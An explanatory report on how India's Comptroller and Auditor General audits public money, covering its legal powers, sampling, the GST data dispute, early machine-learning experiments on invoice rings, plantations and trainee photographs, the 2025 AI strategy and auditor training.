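# The AI audit tools of India's Comptroller and Auditor General

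## India's national auditor and how it checks public money

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) is the constitutional officer who audits the money that the Union and state governments raise and spend. According to Hindustan Times' *CAG develops AI tools for audits, projects ready for pan-India launch*, CAG K. Sanjay Murthy said on 17 November 2026 that access to digital systems lets audit teams examine full sets of transactions. He also said that his department's own AI projects were ready for use across India. Mint's *PM Modi urges CAG to focus audits on small businesses, urban services* reported the same remarks and contrasted full-transaction audits with the older practice of relying on limited samples.

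### Independence and powers

Articles 148 to 151 of the Constitution, which the CAG's *Constitutional Provisions* page reproduces, do much to protect the auditor's independence from the government. The President appoints the CAG but can remove him only in the same way and on the same grounds as a Supreme Court judge. Nobody may cut his pay while he is in office, and after he leaves he may not hold another office under the Union or a state. His office's running costs come from the Consolidated Fund of India, the Union's main account, without a vote in Parliament. Under Article 151 he sends his reports to the President or a state's governor, who must lay them before Parliament or the state legislature. Article 151 sets no deadline for this, and The Federal's *CAG reports put spotlight on governance gaps in PM Modi's flagship schemes* records complaints about slow tabling, reduced output and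 thin staffing.

The Constitution leaves Parliament to define the CAG's duties. India Code's *The Comptroller and Auditor-General's (Duties, Powers and Conditions of Service) Act, 1971* (1971) gives each CAG a term of six years, or until the age of 65 if that comes sooner. He must audit all spending from the Consolidated Funds of the Union and the states and all receipts payable into them. His remit also covers government companies and bodies funded mainly by public grants. Under Section 18, he may inspect any government office that keeps accounts, call for any book, paper or document that bears on a transaction he audits, and question the person in charge, who must answer as fully and as quickly as is reasonable. Section 24 allows him to replace part of a detailed audit with a "limited check", which is the legal basis for sampling.

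The 1971 law refers to books and papers, and the CAG's *Regulations on Audit & Accounts -2020* (2020) specify that the right of access covers electronic data and the information systems that hold it, including systems that a contractor runs for the audited entity (the ministry, office, company or other body under audit). An official who withholds records breaches a statutory duty, but the regulations set no fine. The audit office complains to the official's superiors, and the CAG can report the refusal to the legislature and decline to certify the accounts. The rules alone do not show how well this works. Access has worsened worldwide. OECD's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* cites a survey of 166 national audit bodies in which 44 per cent had timely and unrestricted access to information, down from 70 per cent in 2017, but it gives no separate figure for India.

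### Auditors, accountants and pension clerks

The CAG's staff belong to the Indian Audit and Accounts Department (the Department). The CAG says it has around 600 officers in its senior civil service cadre, some 47,000 other staff and 133 field offices, all under a headquarters in New Delhi. The staff used to be larger, with 60,352 people in October 1990 and 50,994 in August 2007, according to the CAG's *Organisation of C&AG*.

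The Department has audit offices and, separately, accounts and entitlement offices, which do no auditing. It has both because Section 10 of the 1971 Act makes the CAG responsible for compiling government accounts as well as auditing them, unless the President or a governor relieves him of the compiling. Every month a state's treasuries, public works divisions and forest divisions send their figures to the accounts office, which compiles them into accounts for the state government. According to the CAG's *The Catalysts* (2025), eight states had their July 2025 accounts by 10 August, whereas the customary date had been the 25th of the following month.

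The same offices run pension services and the General Provident Fund, a savings scheme for government employees. The Department calls this work on pay, provident funds and pensions "entitlement". Pensioners take grievances to the office of the Accountant General, the usual title for the head of a state-level field office. Financial Express' *CAG sets sights on smarter, AI-led audits* reported in October 2026 that the CAG plans to digitise both pension and provident fund services from end to end. The audit body's AI projects include a tool for pension cases because the Department provides this service as well as auditing. Making the service faster may help pensioners a good deal without uncovering any misspent money.

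### Three kinds of audit

A financial audit checks whether an entity's accounts are complete and give a true and fair view of its finances. The CAG (2026) announced one such audit, of the Union's accounts for 2024–25, on 2 April 2026, the day it reached Parliament. The auditors found ₹12,754.47 crore (a crore is ten million) under the wrong accounting heads, according to Rediff's *CAG flags Rs 12,754 crore misclassification, Rs 54,282 crore in pending UCs* (2026). They also found 33,973 outstanding utilisation certificates, covering ₹54,282 crore. Grant recipients use these certificates to state that the money went to its intended purpose, so a missing one leaves the spending unexplained but does not prove misuse.

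A compliance audit checks whether an office followed the laws and rules that apply to it. In August 2026 the CAG (2026) presented one such report on economic and service ministries, with 14 paragraphs on six ministries and the autonomous bodies under them. It covered the period up to March 2024, so Parliament received it more than two years after that period ended.

In a performance audit, auditors check whether a programme works and whether it uses money economically. The Indian Audit & Accounts Department classes its 2025 report on the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, a national skills training scheme, as a performance audit. According to The Federal's coverage of the report, 94.53 per cent of the beneficiary records had blank or invalid bank details, some of them just a row of ones.

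Auditors can combine the three. For government companies, an accounting firm appointed under company law also audits the accounts, and the CAG may then carry out his own supplementary audit of them.

### One audit, from plan to committee room

A compliance audit of a single office usually starts with the audit office's annual plan, which is based on a risk assessment. The Indian Audit & Accounts Department's *OAD Manual, 2025* (2025), a field manual for the central audit office in Kolkata, mentions a new model for assessing risk. Unless it wants a surprise check, the audit office then writes to the chosen unit with the scope of the audit, the likely length of the visit and the composition of the team. It may also ask for records early and start reading them remotely.

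Field parties are small. In one programme from the CAG's field staff for May 2026, a party of four covers a provident fund office, an agricultural research institute, a government press office and a gallery of modern art. On arrival, the team leader meets the officer in charge to discuss the objectives and areas of concern. Team members then issue queries, which ask the unit to confirm a fact or clear up an entry. They record their conclusions from the records and answers in audit observations. Each observation must state the rule or other criterion, the evidence and the conclusion, and the team leader must approve it. The two sides go through the observations at a closing meeting, and the minutes record any disagreement.

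The audit team then lists its observations in an inspection report, which goes to the head of the unit. A CAG checklist for the draft covers whether team members kept daily diaries of the records they checked, whether the report gives a source for its evidence, and how many paragraphs of earlier inspection reports remain unsettled. The last item suggests that observations can stay unsettled for a long time. Most observations go no further than the inspection report.

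To escalate a matter, the audit office writes a draft paragraph and sends it by name to the Secretary, the department's senior civil servant. The Secretary has to say whether the department accepts the facts and figures and, if it does not, supply documents to show why. If no final reply arrives in time, the audit office proceeds as though the government had no comment. A good reply can lead the office to change or remove the paragraph. The remaining paragraphs go into an audit report, which the CAG signs and sends to the government to lay before the legislature.

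The department must then prepare an action taken note on each paragraph about it. The note explains how the loss or failure happened, what the department has done to establish who was responsible, and how much money it has recovered. The audit office vets the note, normally within a month, and the department submits it to the Public Accounts Committee. This committee of legislators can call officials to a hearing and make recommendations, which the government answers in a further note. A separate Committee on Public Undertakings deals with state-owned companies.

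The share of money recovered after an audit varies widely. Business Standard's *CAG impact report shows recoveries worth ₹4,251 crore after audit in FY26* describes cases from the CAG's own report on his impact. Telangana had recovered all of the ₹65.45 crore it overpaid to contractors on one project. Maharashtra, which made duplicate payments of ₹3.84 crore during the Covid-19 pandemic, had recovered about 24 per cent by December 2024. The CAG prioritised cases with clear corrective action for his report, so typical cases probably turn out less well.

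The CAG said in November 2026 that his auditors had covered more than 34,000 units in the year and issued 27,000 inspection reports. According to Asianet Newsable's *CAG Audit Interventions Lead to Rs 4251 Crore Recoveries in FY26*, he signed 249 reports for legislatures in 2025–26, 39 on the Union and 210 on states, up from 156 the year before. That is far fewer than the number of inspection reports, even though one audit report can draw on visits to many offices. The Tribune's *Audit a forward-looking instrument of reform* (2025) described a new portal that links nearly ten lakh (one million) audited entities with their audit offices. If these entities are defined the same way as the 34,000 units, auditors reach only about one in thirty each year, but the definitions may differ, so the ratio is a rough guide.

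### What a sample finds and what it misses

With numbers like these, auditors have to choose which offices to visit and then which transactions to check in each one. Checking a payment properly takes time because an auditor has to compare it with the order that sanctioned it, the bill, the receipt and the relevant rule.

A simple random sample gives every payment the same chance of selection. For a risk-based sample, the auditor picks payments with features that have been linked to problems before, such as an unusually large sum, a new supplier or a burst of spending in the last week of the financial year.

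If 100 of one million payments are improper and an auditor checks 1,000 at random, each improper payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The probability that the sample misses all 100 is about 0.999 to the power of 100, or 0.905, so the auditor has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing even one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to check about 29,500 payments, and would still expect to find only about three of the 100.

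Risk-based selection can find far more improper payments with the same effort. Suppose that all 100 improper payments are among 20,000 that share some warning sign. A sample of 1,000 from that group will contain about five of them on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99 per cent. But the auditor has to know which sign to look for. An auditor who checks only large contracts will miss the diversion of small pensions, however carefully they read. Nor can the auditor use the rate of improper payments in the suspicious group to estimate the rate among the other 980,000.

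Some faults hardly show in single records. When an office pays the same benefit twice to the same person, each payment can look regular. A random sample of 1,000 payments from a million has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including both payments in a given pair. Unless the auditor looks up each sampled person in the complete list, the duplicate stays hidden. Checking all transactions could close this kind of gap.

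Random sampling is good at measuring how common a fault is. If 5 per cent of the million payments were improper, a random sample of 1,000 would usually estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and the auditor would read only a thousandth of the records. A sample of the same size would be nearly as accurate for ten million payments. A fault as common as the bad bank details in the skills scheme would show up in the first few records. If a sample of 1,000 contained no faults, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, though that could still mean nearly 3,000 bad payments in a million.

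The CAG's auditors use samples for this kind of estimate. For a railway audit, they surveyed 2,426 passengers on 96 selected trains and found 40 per cent unhappy with the toilets, according to NDTV's *Comptroller And Auditor General Of India Cag* page. A purely random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider because passengers on the same train share toilets, and the estimate also depends on how the auditors selected the trains.

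Random checks remain useful even where auditors have good ideas about risk, as a British case shows. The UK tax authority introduced a programme of mandatory random enquiries into claims for research and development tax relief. Civil Service World's *NAO review of audits finds common issues across government* reports that the programme showed higher error and fraud among small and medium-sized firms than the authority had estimated. Enquiries into suspicious claims alone could not have established this, because they leave out the claims that nobody suspects.

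## Digital records and the first AI experiments, up to early 2025

Auditors can check every transaction only if a computer can read the records. Over the 2000s and 2010s, Indian governments moved much of their routine business onto computers. State treasuries began to process bills electronically, and the Department's accounts offices built databases of the vouchers that treasuries sent them. Tenders moved to online portals, which record who bid for each contract. In July 2017 the goods and services tax (GST) replaced a range of national and state taxes, and businesses across the country began to register, pay and file returns through a single online system.

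Shashi Kant Sharma, the CAG at the time of the 2015 data policy described below, spoke of a "digital data explosion". According to TaxGuru, he said that auditors had once been content with the audited body's own data but could now examine it alongside related data from other sources. For example, looking up a vehicle can reveal problems that an e-way bill alone does not show. Traders need this bill to move goods, and it records the details of the load before the journey starts, according to Taxo's *CAG report flags flaws in e-way bill system under GST* (2025). The CAG of India's *Audit Report on GST for the year ended 31 March 2023* (2025) lists nine bills in Madhya Pradesh for goods that supposedly travelled on two-wheelers, in passenger vehicles, or in scrapped or stolen vehicles.

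Electronic records can also be empty or wrong. Shukla (2026), in *Integrating AI and Machine Learning Technique in IT Audit*, cites an audit of the maintenance software at ONGC, the state oil company, where 97.86 per cent of the asset numbers and all the warranty fields were blank. An auditor who analyses every record in such a system will learn much more about the system than about the equipment.

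### The analytics centre

In September 2015, the CAG adopted the *Big Data Management Policy for Indian Audit and Accounts Department*. Auditors had previously planned audits using a small sample of the available data, and under the policy they would analyse almost all of it. A task force worked out the details by May 2016, and the Department set up the Centre for Data Management and Analytics (CDMA) in June. The CAG, Shashi Kant Sharma, inaugurated it on 6 September (Business Standard, *CAG Shashi Kant Sharma inaugurates centre for data analytics*, 2016).

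The Department chose to spread data analytics skills across all its offices rather than gather its analysts in one place. Mathew (2017), then a director at the CDMA, explains in *Data Analytics in SAI India* that it did so because field offices plan and carry out most audits and know their subjects. Every field audit office formed a data analytics group, and the CDMA became a facilitator. It ran 12 hands-on courses in 2016–17 and planned to train more than 1,000 officials the following year.

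By August 2017 the Department had about 25 pilot projects, on subjects such as pensions, rail freight, electricity and health insurance, and had finished the data analysis in half of them. One dealt with a state's contingent bills. An official can draw money for a contingency on a short "abstract" bill but must later submit a detailed one, so matching the abstract bills to the detailed ones shows which advances nobody has accounted for.

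Mathew wrote about analysing all transactions, but mostly to draw better risk-based samples before a visit. He also wanted each analysis to become a model that an office could rerun on the next year's data. The CAG of India's *Guidelines on Data Analytics* sets the same aim and calls a regular supply of data crucial, but the CAG was struggling to get GST data even once.

### The dispute over tax data

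The CAG first asked the Department of Revenue for nationwide GST data in 2016, before the tax began. The Goods and Services Tax Network (GSTN), a company set up to run the tax's computer systems, held the records and refused to share them. According to Scroll.in, GSTN argued that the CAG did not have the same rights over a private firm as over public bodies, and that GSTN was only a "pass through" portal. The CAG protested to the Finance Ministry.

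As a compromise, the Department of Revenue offered to let auditors send in queries and receive the matching data. In the CAG of India's *Report No. 11 of 2019 (Indirect Taxes)* (2019), the auditors called this unworkable because they could neither frame the queries nor run their algorithms without the full data. An auditor who suspects a particular firm can ask for its returns, but one looking for a ring of colluding firms does not yet know whose returns to ask for. The indirect tax board eventually shared summary statistics for each tax district and state, without individual transactions.

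The board also withheld data on transitional credits, the tax credits that firms carried over from the old taxes into GST. Firms had claimed more than ₹65,000 crore of these by September 2017. The board did not give the auditors even its list of 50,000 claims for its own officers to verify, so the auditors went back to checking cases in the field. They examined 2,119 cases that tax officers had been responsible for verifying and found omissions in 309, or 15 per cent, involving ₹392.91 crore.

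The auditors took this as a sign of many more errors among all the claims. That is plausible, but they had picked the offices to visit by other signs of risk, so 15 per cent may be too high for the country as a whole. The report reached Parliament on 30 July 2019, according to the CAG of India's *Audit Report on GST Tabled in Parliament* (2019). The report contained 42 of the stronger cases, worth ₹107.39 crore. The ministry accepted 33 of them, worth only ₹14.58 crore.

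Auditors examined GSTN's software in 2018 and again between October 2019 and July 2020, when they included the e-way bill system, according to the CAG of India's *Report No. 20 of 2026 (Indirect Taxes)* (2026). These audits of how the software worked did not require a standing copy of every taxpayer's returns, and the CAG was still asking for unrestricted access in March 2021. VATupdate's *CAG could get more access to taxpayers' data* (2021) reported that the GST Council, in which the Union and the states decide tax policy together, was expected to take a position on the request soon. It is unclear whether or how the Council settled the matter. By 2023 the auditors had at least a selected set of e-way bills, which they used for one of their first AI experiments.

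### Rings of invoices

The CAG of India's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework* (2025) describes three early experiments, on circular trading, forest plantations and trainees' photographs. The CAG's *Compendium on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a collection of cases from several countries' audit bodies for a G20 group, covers the trading and photograph cases in more detail.

In circular trading, firms invoice each other in a ring without supplying any goods. If A invoices B for ₹1 crore of steel, B invoices C for the same amount and C invoices A, each firm can show ₹1 crore of sales, which may help it borrow more from a bank. At a tax rate of 18 per cent, A owes ₹18 lakh on its sale to B but has a credit of ₹18 lakh for the tax on its purchase from C, so it pays nothing. The same goes for B and C. If C then disappears without paying its tax while A uses the credit against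 a real tax bill, the government loses ₹18 lakh.

A program can look for rings by treating each firm as a point and each e-way bill as an arrow from the seller to the buyer. It starts at one firm, A, and follows the arrows to A's customers, then to their customers, and so on. A path that returns to A is a ring. The program stops following a path after a set number of steps, and then repeats the search from the next firm.

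Longer rings take far more computation to find because the number of paths multiplies at each step. If every firm has ten customers, there are 1,000 paths of three steps from A and 100 million paths of eight steps. Programmers can shorten the search by first discarding firms that only buy or only sell, since these cannot be part of a ring. They can also search four steps forward from A and four steps backward, about 10,000 paths in each direction, and see where the two searches meet. The CAG reported finding circular transactions of "up to 8 iterations", which presumably means rings of up to eight sales, but did not name the algorithm it used.

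Many rings are legitimate. A steel mill may sell to a parts maker, which sells its offcuts to a scrap dealer, which sells them back to the mill. Long rings also arise by chance. A large network where each firm has ten customers picked at random would contain, on average, about 333 rings of three firms (10³ ÷ 3) and about 12.5 million rings of eight (10⁸ ÷ 8). Real trade is not random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a ring alone proves little. Auditors can narrow the list by keeping only rings in which the goods, amounts and dates fit together. The CAG advised looking at the type, quantity and value of the goods and sending high-risk cases for field checks.

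The search can also miss fraud. Small consignments may not need an e-way bill, and services are not transported by lorry, so a ring that trades in consultancy would leave no arrows in this network.

The CAG said only that the model discovered "several" transactions or patterns. The published accounts do not give the number of bills or firms, the period, the tax at stake or the share of rings that turned out to be fraudulent. The model was "trained and tested" on the bills, which suggests some machine learning on top of a plain search, but the CAG did not explain what it learned. The later audit in Madhya Pradesh found that a group of taxpayers had traded in a circle with a turnover of ₹2.92 crore and that the tax system had raised no risk flag, but that audit may have used another method. The CAG also published a national audit of e-way bills, *Report No. 12 of 2025 (Performance Audit)* (2025),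 but nothing clearly ties it to the experiment either.

### Trees and trenches in Odisha

A forest department may plant fewer trees than it reports, or different species, or trees that soon die. Checking on foot takes a long time, so for an audit of plantations in the eastern state of Odisha, the auditors tried to do part of the checking from images.

They trained a machine learning system on pictures of leaves and other features to tell the species apart. Such a system usually learns from pictures that people have labelled, then gives each new picture a probability for every species in its training pictures. It cannot correctly identify a species missing from those pictures. Even a system that gets nine trees in ten right would make a plantation of 1,000 teak trees seem to contain about 100 trees of other species.

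The auditors also used algorithms to count trees and trenches and to estimate tree height and canopy density, the share of the ground that tree crowns cover. Canopy density is fairly easy to measure from above because a program only has to classify each small patch of the image as crown or not crown. Counting trees is harder because two trees whose crowns touch can look like one, and tall grass can hide saplings. The auditors also analysed drainage patterns to judge whether the trenches, which foresters dig to hold rainwater, worked. The CAG did not say whether the images came from drones, satellites or people on the ground, how many sites they covered, or how the algorithms' counts compared with manual counts.

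The experiment was probably part of a performance audit that ran from May 2019 to February 2021 in 13 of Odisha's 49 forest divisions. Down To Earth's *Eucalyptus, acacia and teak, not sal* (2022) reported the audit's findings. Between 2013–14 and 2017–18, the state missed its planting targets by 11.98 to 50.89 per cent. The auditors blamed poor coordination and planning and the wrong choice of sites and species. Auditors can calculate such shortfalls from the department's own figures, so the image analysis may have contributed little to these numbers. It would have been more useful for judging species and survival.

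The auditors used image analysis again for a 2026 report on the Green India Mission, a national forestry programme. They assessed 153 plantation sites in nine states using satellite images and experts from the Indian Institute of Science, according to Mathrubhumi's *CAG report exposes Green India Mission failures*. In Odisha, they found that the state had planted trees in forests where canopy density was already as high as 90 per cent, so the young trees grew poorly.

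### Photographs of trainees

The third experiment covered a national digital literacy programme, which Swarajya's *AI helps CAG identify fake beneficiaries of government schemes* names as the Digital Saksharta Abhiyan. Training centres taught people to use computers and claimed the cost from the government, and each course required a photograph of the trainee. A dishonest centre could invent trainees and upload any picture. The CDMA built a Python model to find photographs that appeared more than once, different photographs of the same person, and pictures with no person in them.

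Each of these calls for a different technique. The CAG did not publish its code, but the standard methods are well known. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint from each file and looks for duplicates. This is quick, but saving a picture again at a lower quality changes its fingerprint completely. To find altered copies, a program can shrink each picture to a tiny grey grid and record whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, which might give a string of 64 ones and zeros. The strings for two unrelated pictures will differ in about 32 places on average, while those for two versions of the same picture will differ in only a few. This method can miss a picture that someone has cropped or flipped, and it can wrongly match photos of two different people taken in the same chair against the same white wall.

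To recognise one person in two photographs, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512. It has learned to give similar lists to pictures of the same face. The program then measures the distance between the two lists and reports a match if that distance is below a threshold. It misses people who have grown a beard or turned their head if the threshold is strict, and matches siblings if the threshold is loose.

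The number of comparisons makes false matches a serious problem. One million photographs form about 500 billion pairs. If the program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, it will produce about 500,000 false matches. If the photographs come from 1,000 centres with 1,000 trainees each, comparing them only within each centre leaves about 500 million pairs and 500 false matches, but misses anyone whom two centres both claimed for. A correct match may also be innocent if the rules allowed someone to take more than one course.

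To find pictures without people, a program can flag any picture in which it detects no face. It will wrongly flag some dark or blurred portraits, and it may miss a photograph of a film poster that shows a face.

According to the CAG, the model helped to identify duplicate, fake and ineligible beneficiaries. He did not give the number of photographs, flags or confirmed cases, or the money involved, and he does not seem to have published an audit report with these results. The Wire's *Dummy emails, strange bank account numbers, closed centres* reported that a published audit of another programme, the national skills training scheme, found the same photographs used in different states. This is a similar fraud, but the auditors may have found it without AI.

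### Why the experiments stayed separate

The 2023 compendium describes other Indian trials. In one, auditors tested ten machine learning algorithms on 17 features of schools to find fake schools that claimed scholarships, and reported an accuracy above 92 per cent. This is the clearest performance figure from the early work, but it is hard to interpret. If one school in 20 were fake, a program that called every school genuine would be 95 per cent accurate without catching any of the fake ones. The useful figures would be the share of fake schools that the model caught and the share of flagged schools that were fake.

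Another model used students' names to estimate how likely they were to belong to the community whose scholarship quota they had claimed, and flagged those with a probability under 10 per cent. Such a test can flag mostly honest applicants. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students with a certain surname belong to the community, all 50 apply, and ten of the others apply dishonestly. The model would give everyone with that surname a 5 per cent chance and flag all 60 applicants, 50 of whom are honest. The CAG treated the model's flags as outliers for further analysis, and the flags alone could not have justified more than that.

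For tenders, auditors drew a network of bidders, with stronger links between firms that had often bid for the same contracts. They then looked for groups in which every firm was linked to every other. This avoids testing every possible group, since 1,000 firms can form over eight trillion groups of five. These groups, too, often have an innocent explanation, because a specialised trade may have only five suppliers.

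By 2023 the auditors had shown that they could search evidence, such as networks and photographs, that would be very hard to check by hand. But they mostly built each model for one audit and one set of data. The 2016 decision to spread skills across the field offices probably contributed, since one office could develop a useful model without the others learning of it. By contrast, according to the same compendium, Indonesia's auditors collected tender data from more than 600 government portals into one database and ran their checks on a shared platform. In April 2025 the CAG was still only proposing a central store of AI models for his offices.

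The CAG was also short of people to maintain its AI models. In November 2024, the CAG's *Expression of Interest (EOI) for Human Resources at CAG Office* (2024) invited agencies to supply staff who could develop AI models, monitor their performance and update them. The CAG had not published how many of the photograph model's flags were false. An office that wanted to borrow the model would have needed that figure, because a field party of four can follow up only a limited number of flags.

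## The April 2025 strategy and the training of auditors

In April 2025 the CAG published his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework*, meant to take the Department beyond separate experiments. Bhardwaj's *CAG bets on AI, cyber audits and sovereign LLM* lists the strategy's four parts as officials described them: using AI in audits and office work, auditing the AI that government departments use, training, and research with the computing equipment to support it. The CDMA, the Department's analytics centre, would build tools and put them on a portal for the field offices.

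### Uses at each stage of an audit

When planning audits, an audit office could use AI to group similar entities. For example, if it has figures on 500 schools, such as spending per pupil and the share of money spent in March, a clustering program can group schools with similar figures. A school that fits no group may deserve a visit, though there may be an ordinary explanation, such as its being the only boarding school in the district.

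For the audit itself, the CAG of India suggested testing every transaction against the rules and then looking for patterns in the errors. If 900 of 1,000 overpayments came from offices with the same payroll software, the auditor would examine the software before blaming the clerks. At the reporting stage, AI could translate a report into other Indian languages. During follow-up, it could process departments' replies to audit observations and pick out those that need action.

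Some of the listed tasks hardly need AI. Ordinary software can send a department a standard reminder every six months. A program that assesses replies could save more time, but its mistakes would matter more. If it classified a fluent but evasive reply as a full answer, the audit office might drop a valid observation. The CAG did not rank the tasks by value, cost or risk.

### Auditing the government's own AI

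The CAG also plans to audit AI systems that departments use, such as the railway booking service's chatbot, a traffic management app in Bengaluru and the tax authorities' tools for spotting discrepancies in returns. Auditors would ask whether the department oversees the system properly, whether its developers used suitable data and tested it before launch, and whether the system is secure and its output accurate. Their focus would depend on which of four maturity levels the department's AI has reached. For "experimental" AI, such as a simple chatbot, they would look at the data, the design and the choice of vendor. "Emerging and functional" AI helps with particular tasks, such as processing documents, so auditors would check that it is reliable and that officials can explain its recommendations. When AI is "strategic and integrated", a core service such as tax processing depends on it, and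 auditors would concentrate on security, continuing oversight and compliance with the law. For "transformative" AI, such as a nationwide platform for public services, they would examine everything from the first design to actual performance, including any public consultation.

The checklists for these audits cover the model's training records, any decline in its performance since launch, and its precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it flags). The CAG had published neither precision nor recall for his own three early experiments. He deferred a dedicated guide to auditing AI.

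### Risks and remedies

A model that learns from biased data can produce biased results. The CAG's main remedy is validation, which includes running models on historical data. For example, auditors could take 1,000 claims from an old audit that found 40 of them improper, and give the model the claims without the results. If it flags 60 claims and 30 of those are improper, its precision is 50 per cent and its recall 75 per cent. But the old audit may have missed some improper claims. If auditors had checked city hospitals thoroughly but rural clinics only briefly, a model that overlooked improper claims from those clinics could still score well.

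The CAG also asked for sensitivity tests, in which auditors change an assumption slightly and check whether the results hold. Suppose a model flags offices that make payments above ₹10 lakh in the last week of the financial year. If raising the threshold to ₹11 lakh removes half the offices from the list, the result depends too much on an arbitrary choice.

Data breaches are another risk, because the Department holds other bodies' records in trust. The CAG called for regular security assessments and secure ways of building models. He also expected resistance from officials used to traditional methods, and proposed to overcome it gradually with awareness sessions and training. This may work for staff who find the tools unfamiliar, but it will not help much with those who object to repeatedly investigating false positives.

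Audited entities might dispute a model's conclusions or respond with their own AI analysis. The CAG wanted auditors to explain their methods in advance, invite suggestions and show that the model is reliable. Early disclosure carries a risk, since an office that knows about a ₹10 lakh limit can split its next large bill in two. The risk is smaller for payments already on record.

Many findings would not depend on the model. If the model's flag leads an auditor to a forged receipt, the receipt is the evidence, and nobody has to defend the model. Disputes will be harder to settle when the model's output is the evidence, as with an estimate of how many trees a plantation contains.

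### No thresholds and no deadlines

The CAG set no minimum accuracy for any tool and no date for any task. He wrote mostly about what the Department "may" do and left a time-bound action plan for later. He could have required each team to set its own accuracy threshold before a trial and publish the result, because without a threshold it is hard to say when a trial has failed. A single threshold for every tool would make little sense, since a false positive might waste an hour of an auditor's time in one audit and delay a widow's pension in another.

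By early December 2026 the CAG did not seem to have published a time-bound plan or the guide to auditing AI. The closest thing to a plan is the CAG of India's *Establishment of a Sovereign AI & Data Platform with Agentic AI Applications* (2026), a call for expressions of interest from technology companies. It has four phases but no dates, starting with basic infrastructure and ending with use in state offices across the country. The CAG left accuracy benchmarks to the next stage of the procurement and wanted the supplier to help define a five-year AI roadmap. Shortlisted bidders would have to demonstrate a tool on artificial or anonymised data, with 15 of the 100 marks for accuracy and relevance. They would need at least 38 of the 55 marks for the underlying platform, but accuracy had no minimum. The call explicitly did not commit the CAG to buying anything.

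Parts of the Department have set firmer requirements. The headquarters wing for the central region has a target of 30 per cent for desk reviews that use AI or machine learning, according to the CAG, and links its targets to the performance assessments of office heads. This gives managers a reason to use the tools, but an office could meet the target without finding anything new. In early 2026, one field office required its audit groups to name teams to give regular feedback on the CAG's language model, according to an office order from the CAG of India. The Tribune reported in *CAG set to deploy AI-based audit tools across departments* that officers would present a deployment roadmap for the whole Department in November 2026, 19 months after the strategy.

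### Training 5,000 officers

The CAG had begun to push AI training before he published the strategy. In late 2024, headquarters sent a circular telling all staff to enrol in at least one free online course, with AI and machine learning among the suggestions (CAG of India, 2024). In February 2025, he signed two agreements with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), an engineering university in Chennai (CAG of India, *Two MoU signed with IIT Madras will enhance Audit Skill Sets*, 2025).

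The main programme at IIT Madras is a nine-month course, mostly online, in data science, AI and cybersecurity. *PG Diploma Course in AI and Data Sciences* (2025), from the Office of the Principal Accountant General (Audit), Bihar, put it at 900 hours over about 40 weeks, or more than 22 hours a week. Each office could nominate up to three assistant audit officers and two senior audit officers. Assistant officers needed four years in the post, and senior officers needed at least five years left before retirement, presumably so that the Department would benefit from the training. Offices were to choose people for their competence, eagerness to learn and IT experience. Staff in Bihar had until 1 p.m. the next day to apply.

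Participants start with basic statistics and Python, a programming language, and go on to machine learning and databases. Cybersecurity takes up 180 hours of theory and 180 of lab work, or 40 per cent of the course. The case studies in the other parts come mainly from business and medicine, and cover topics such as used-car prices, airline customers and pneumonia in X-rays. The topic closest to an auditor's work is probably credit card fraud. Participants therefore have to apply the methods to public money largely on their own, perhaps in their group projects.

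The Department pays the fee. The CAG of India also set a reward of ₹25,000 for passing, compared with ₹10,000 for other courses of 12 weeks or more.

According to Bhardwaj, officials said in February 2026 that they aimed to train about 5,000 officers in data science, AI and cybersecurity. That is a little over a tenth of the workforce. If all 133 field offices filled their five places, one round of the course would train 665 people, plus any members of the senior civil service cadre. The Department would need about eight rounds to reach 5,000. It could get there sooner if shorter courses count, such as the six-week foundation programme described in Business Standard's *CAG offers AI, data analytics training to global audit institutions* (2026).

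The CAG does not appear to have published the number of officers trained so far. He handed certificates to the first batch on 27 August 2026, but IIT Madras (2026) did not say how many people were in it. He said the officers were already using their new skills in field audits, and some of them demonstrated tools they had built.

On the same day he launched the Certification on Audit of Digital Systems, which is open to the public as well as his staff. Its four-month foundation level is taught online, with exams in person, and AI is one of six subjects. He said the certification would "in time" be mandatory for officers who audit digital systems, but gave no date. The AI certificate is valid for three years, while those in most other subjects are valid for five, according to SWAYAM Plus' *Certification on Audit of Digital Systems*.

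Some auditors also need more training in accountancy. The CAG found that most assistant officers promoted into commercial audit, which covers government companies, had no background in commerce. In May 2025, 48 of them began a one-month course with India's institute of chartered accountants. An auditor who does not know the accounting standard for valuing stock cannot tell whether an AI tool was right to flag a company's valuation.

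### AI Champions and their projects

Thousands of staff were to learn the basics, and the CAG asked a small group of young officers, the AI Champions, to lead projects. Five of them demonstrated five pilots in November 2025 at Audit Diwas, the Department's annual celebration, according to the CAG of India's *Vice President of India Inaugurates CAG's Audit Diwas 2025 Today* (2025). In the wider AI Champions and AI Enablers programme, 17 officers worked with start-ups on 16 projects.

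Little is publicly known about how the CAG chose the projects. The officers initiated the five pilots themselves, so they probably started from problems they knew in their own work. This makes the tools more likely to be useful to someone. But a tool that suits one office's records may fail on another's, particularly if the second office keeps scanned papers in a different language.

In May 2026 the CAG named four applications as his highest priorities, one for pensions, one for income tax and two for financial audits. He did not publish a comparison with the projects he left out. For CAG 101, a separate competition for staff ideas, the CAG published criteria, including whether other offices can copy an idea and whether it has had a demonstrable impact. It is unclear whether the AI projects had to meet similar criteria.

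### Effects on jobs

Two deputy CAGs told Mint in June 2025 that they expected AI and related tools to reduce manual work significantly. One of them, K.S. Subramanian, said in November 2026 that the computer would now do routine work such as calculations on financial statements. But he described the language model as an assistant that could not yet carry out an audit (Kumar, 2026, *CAG to launch in-house LLM for auditors, boost efficiency in audits*). Neither man said how many posts this might affect, and the CAG does not seem to have published an estimate for his workforce of over 40,000. That workforce had already shrunk by more than 9,000 between 1990 and 2007, so a further fall would not necessarily be due to AI.

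The Department has been short of staff for commercial and financial audit, and a proposal would double the commercial audit staff. In July 2025 the CAG appointed 70 accounting firms to help with the financial audits of nearly 300 autonomous and local bodies, as a short- to medium-term measure to fill a gap in capacity. AI tools for company accounts may therefore help the Department catch up on work before they replace any staff.

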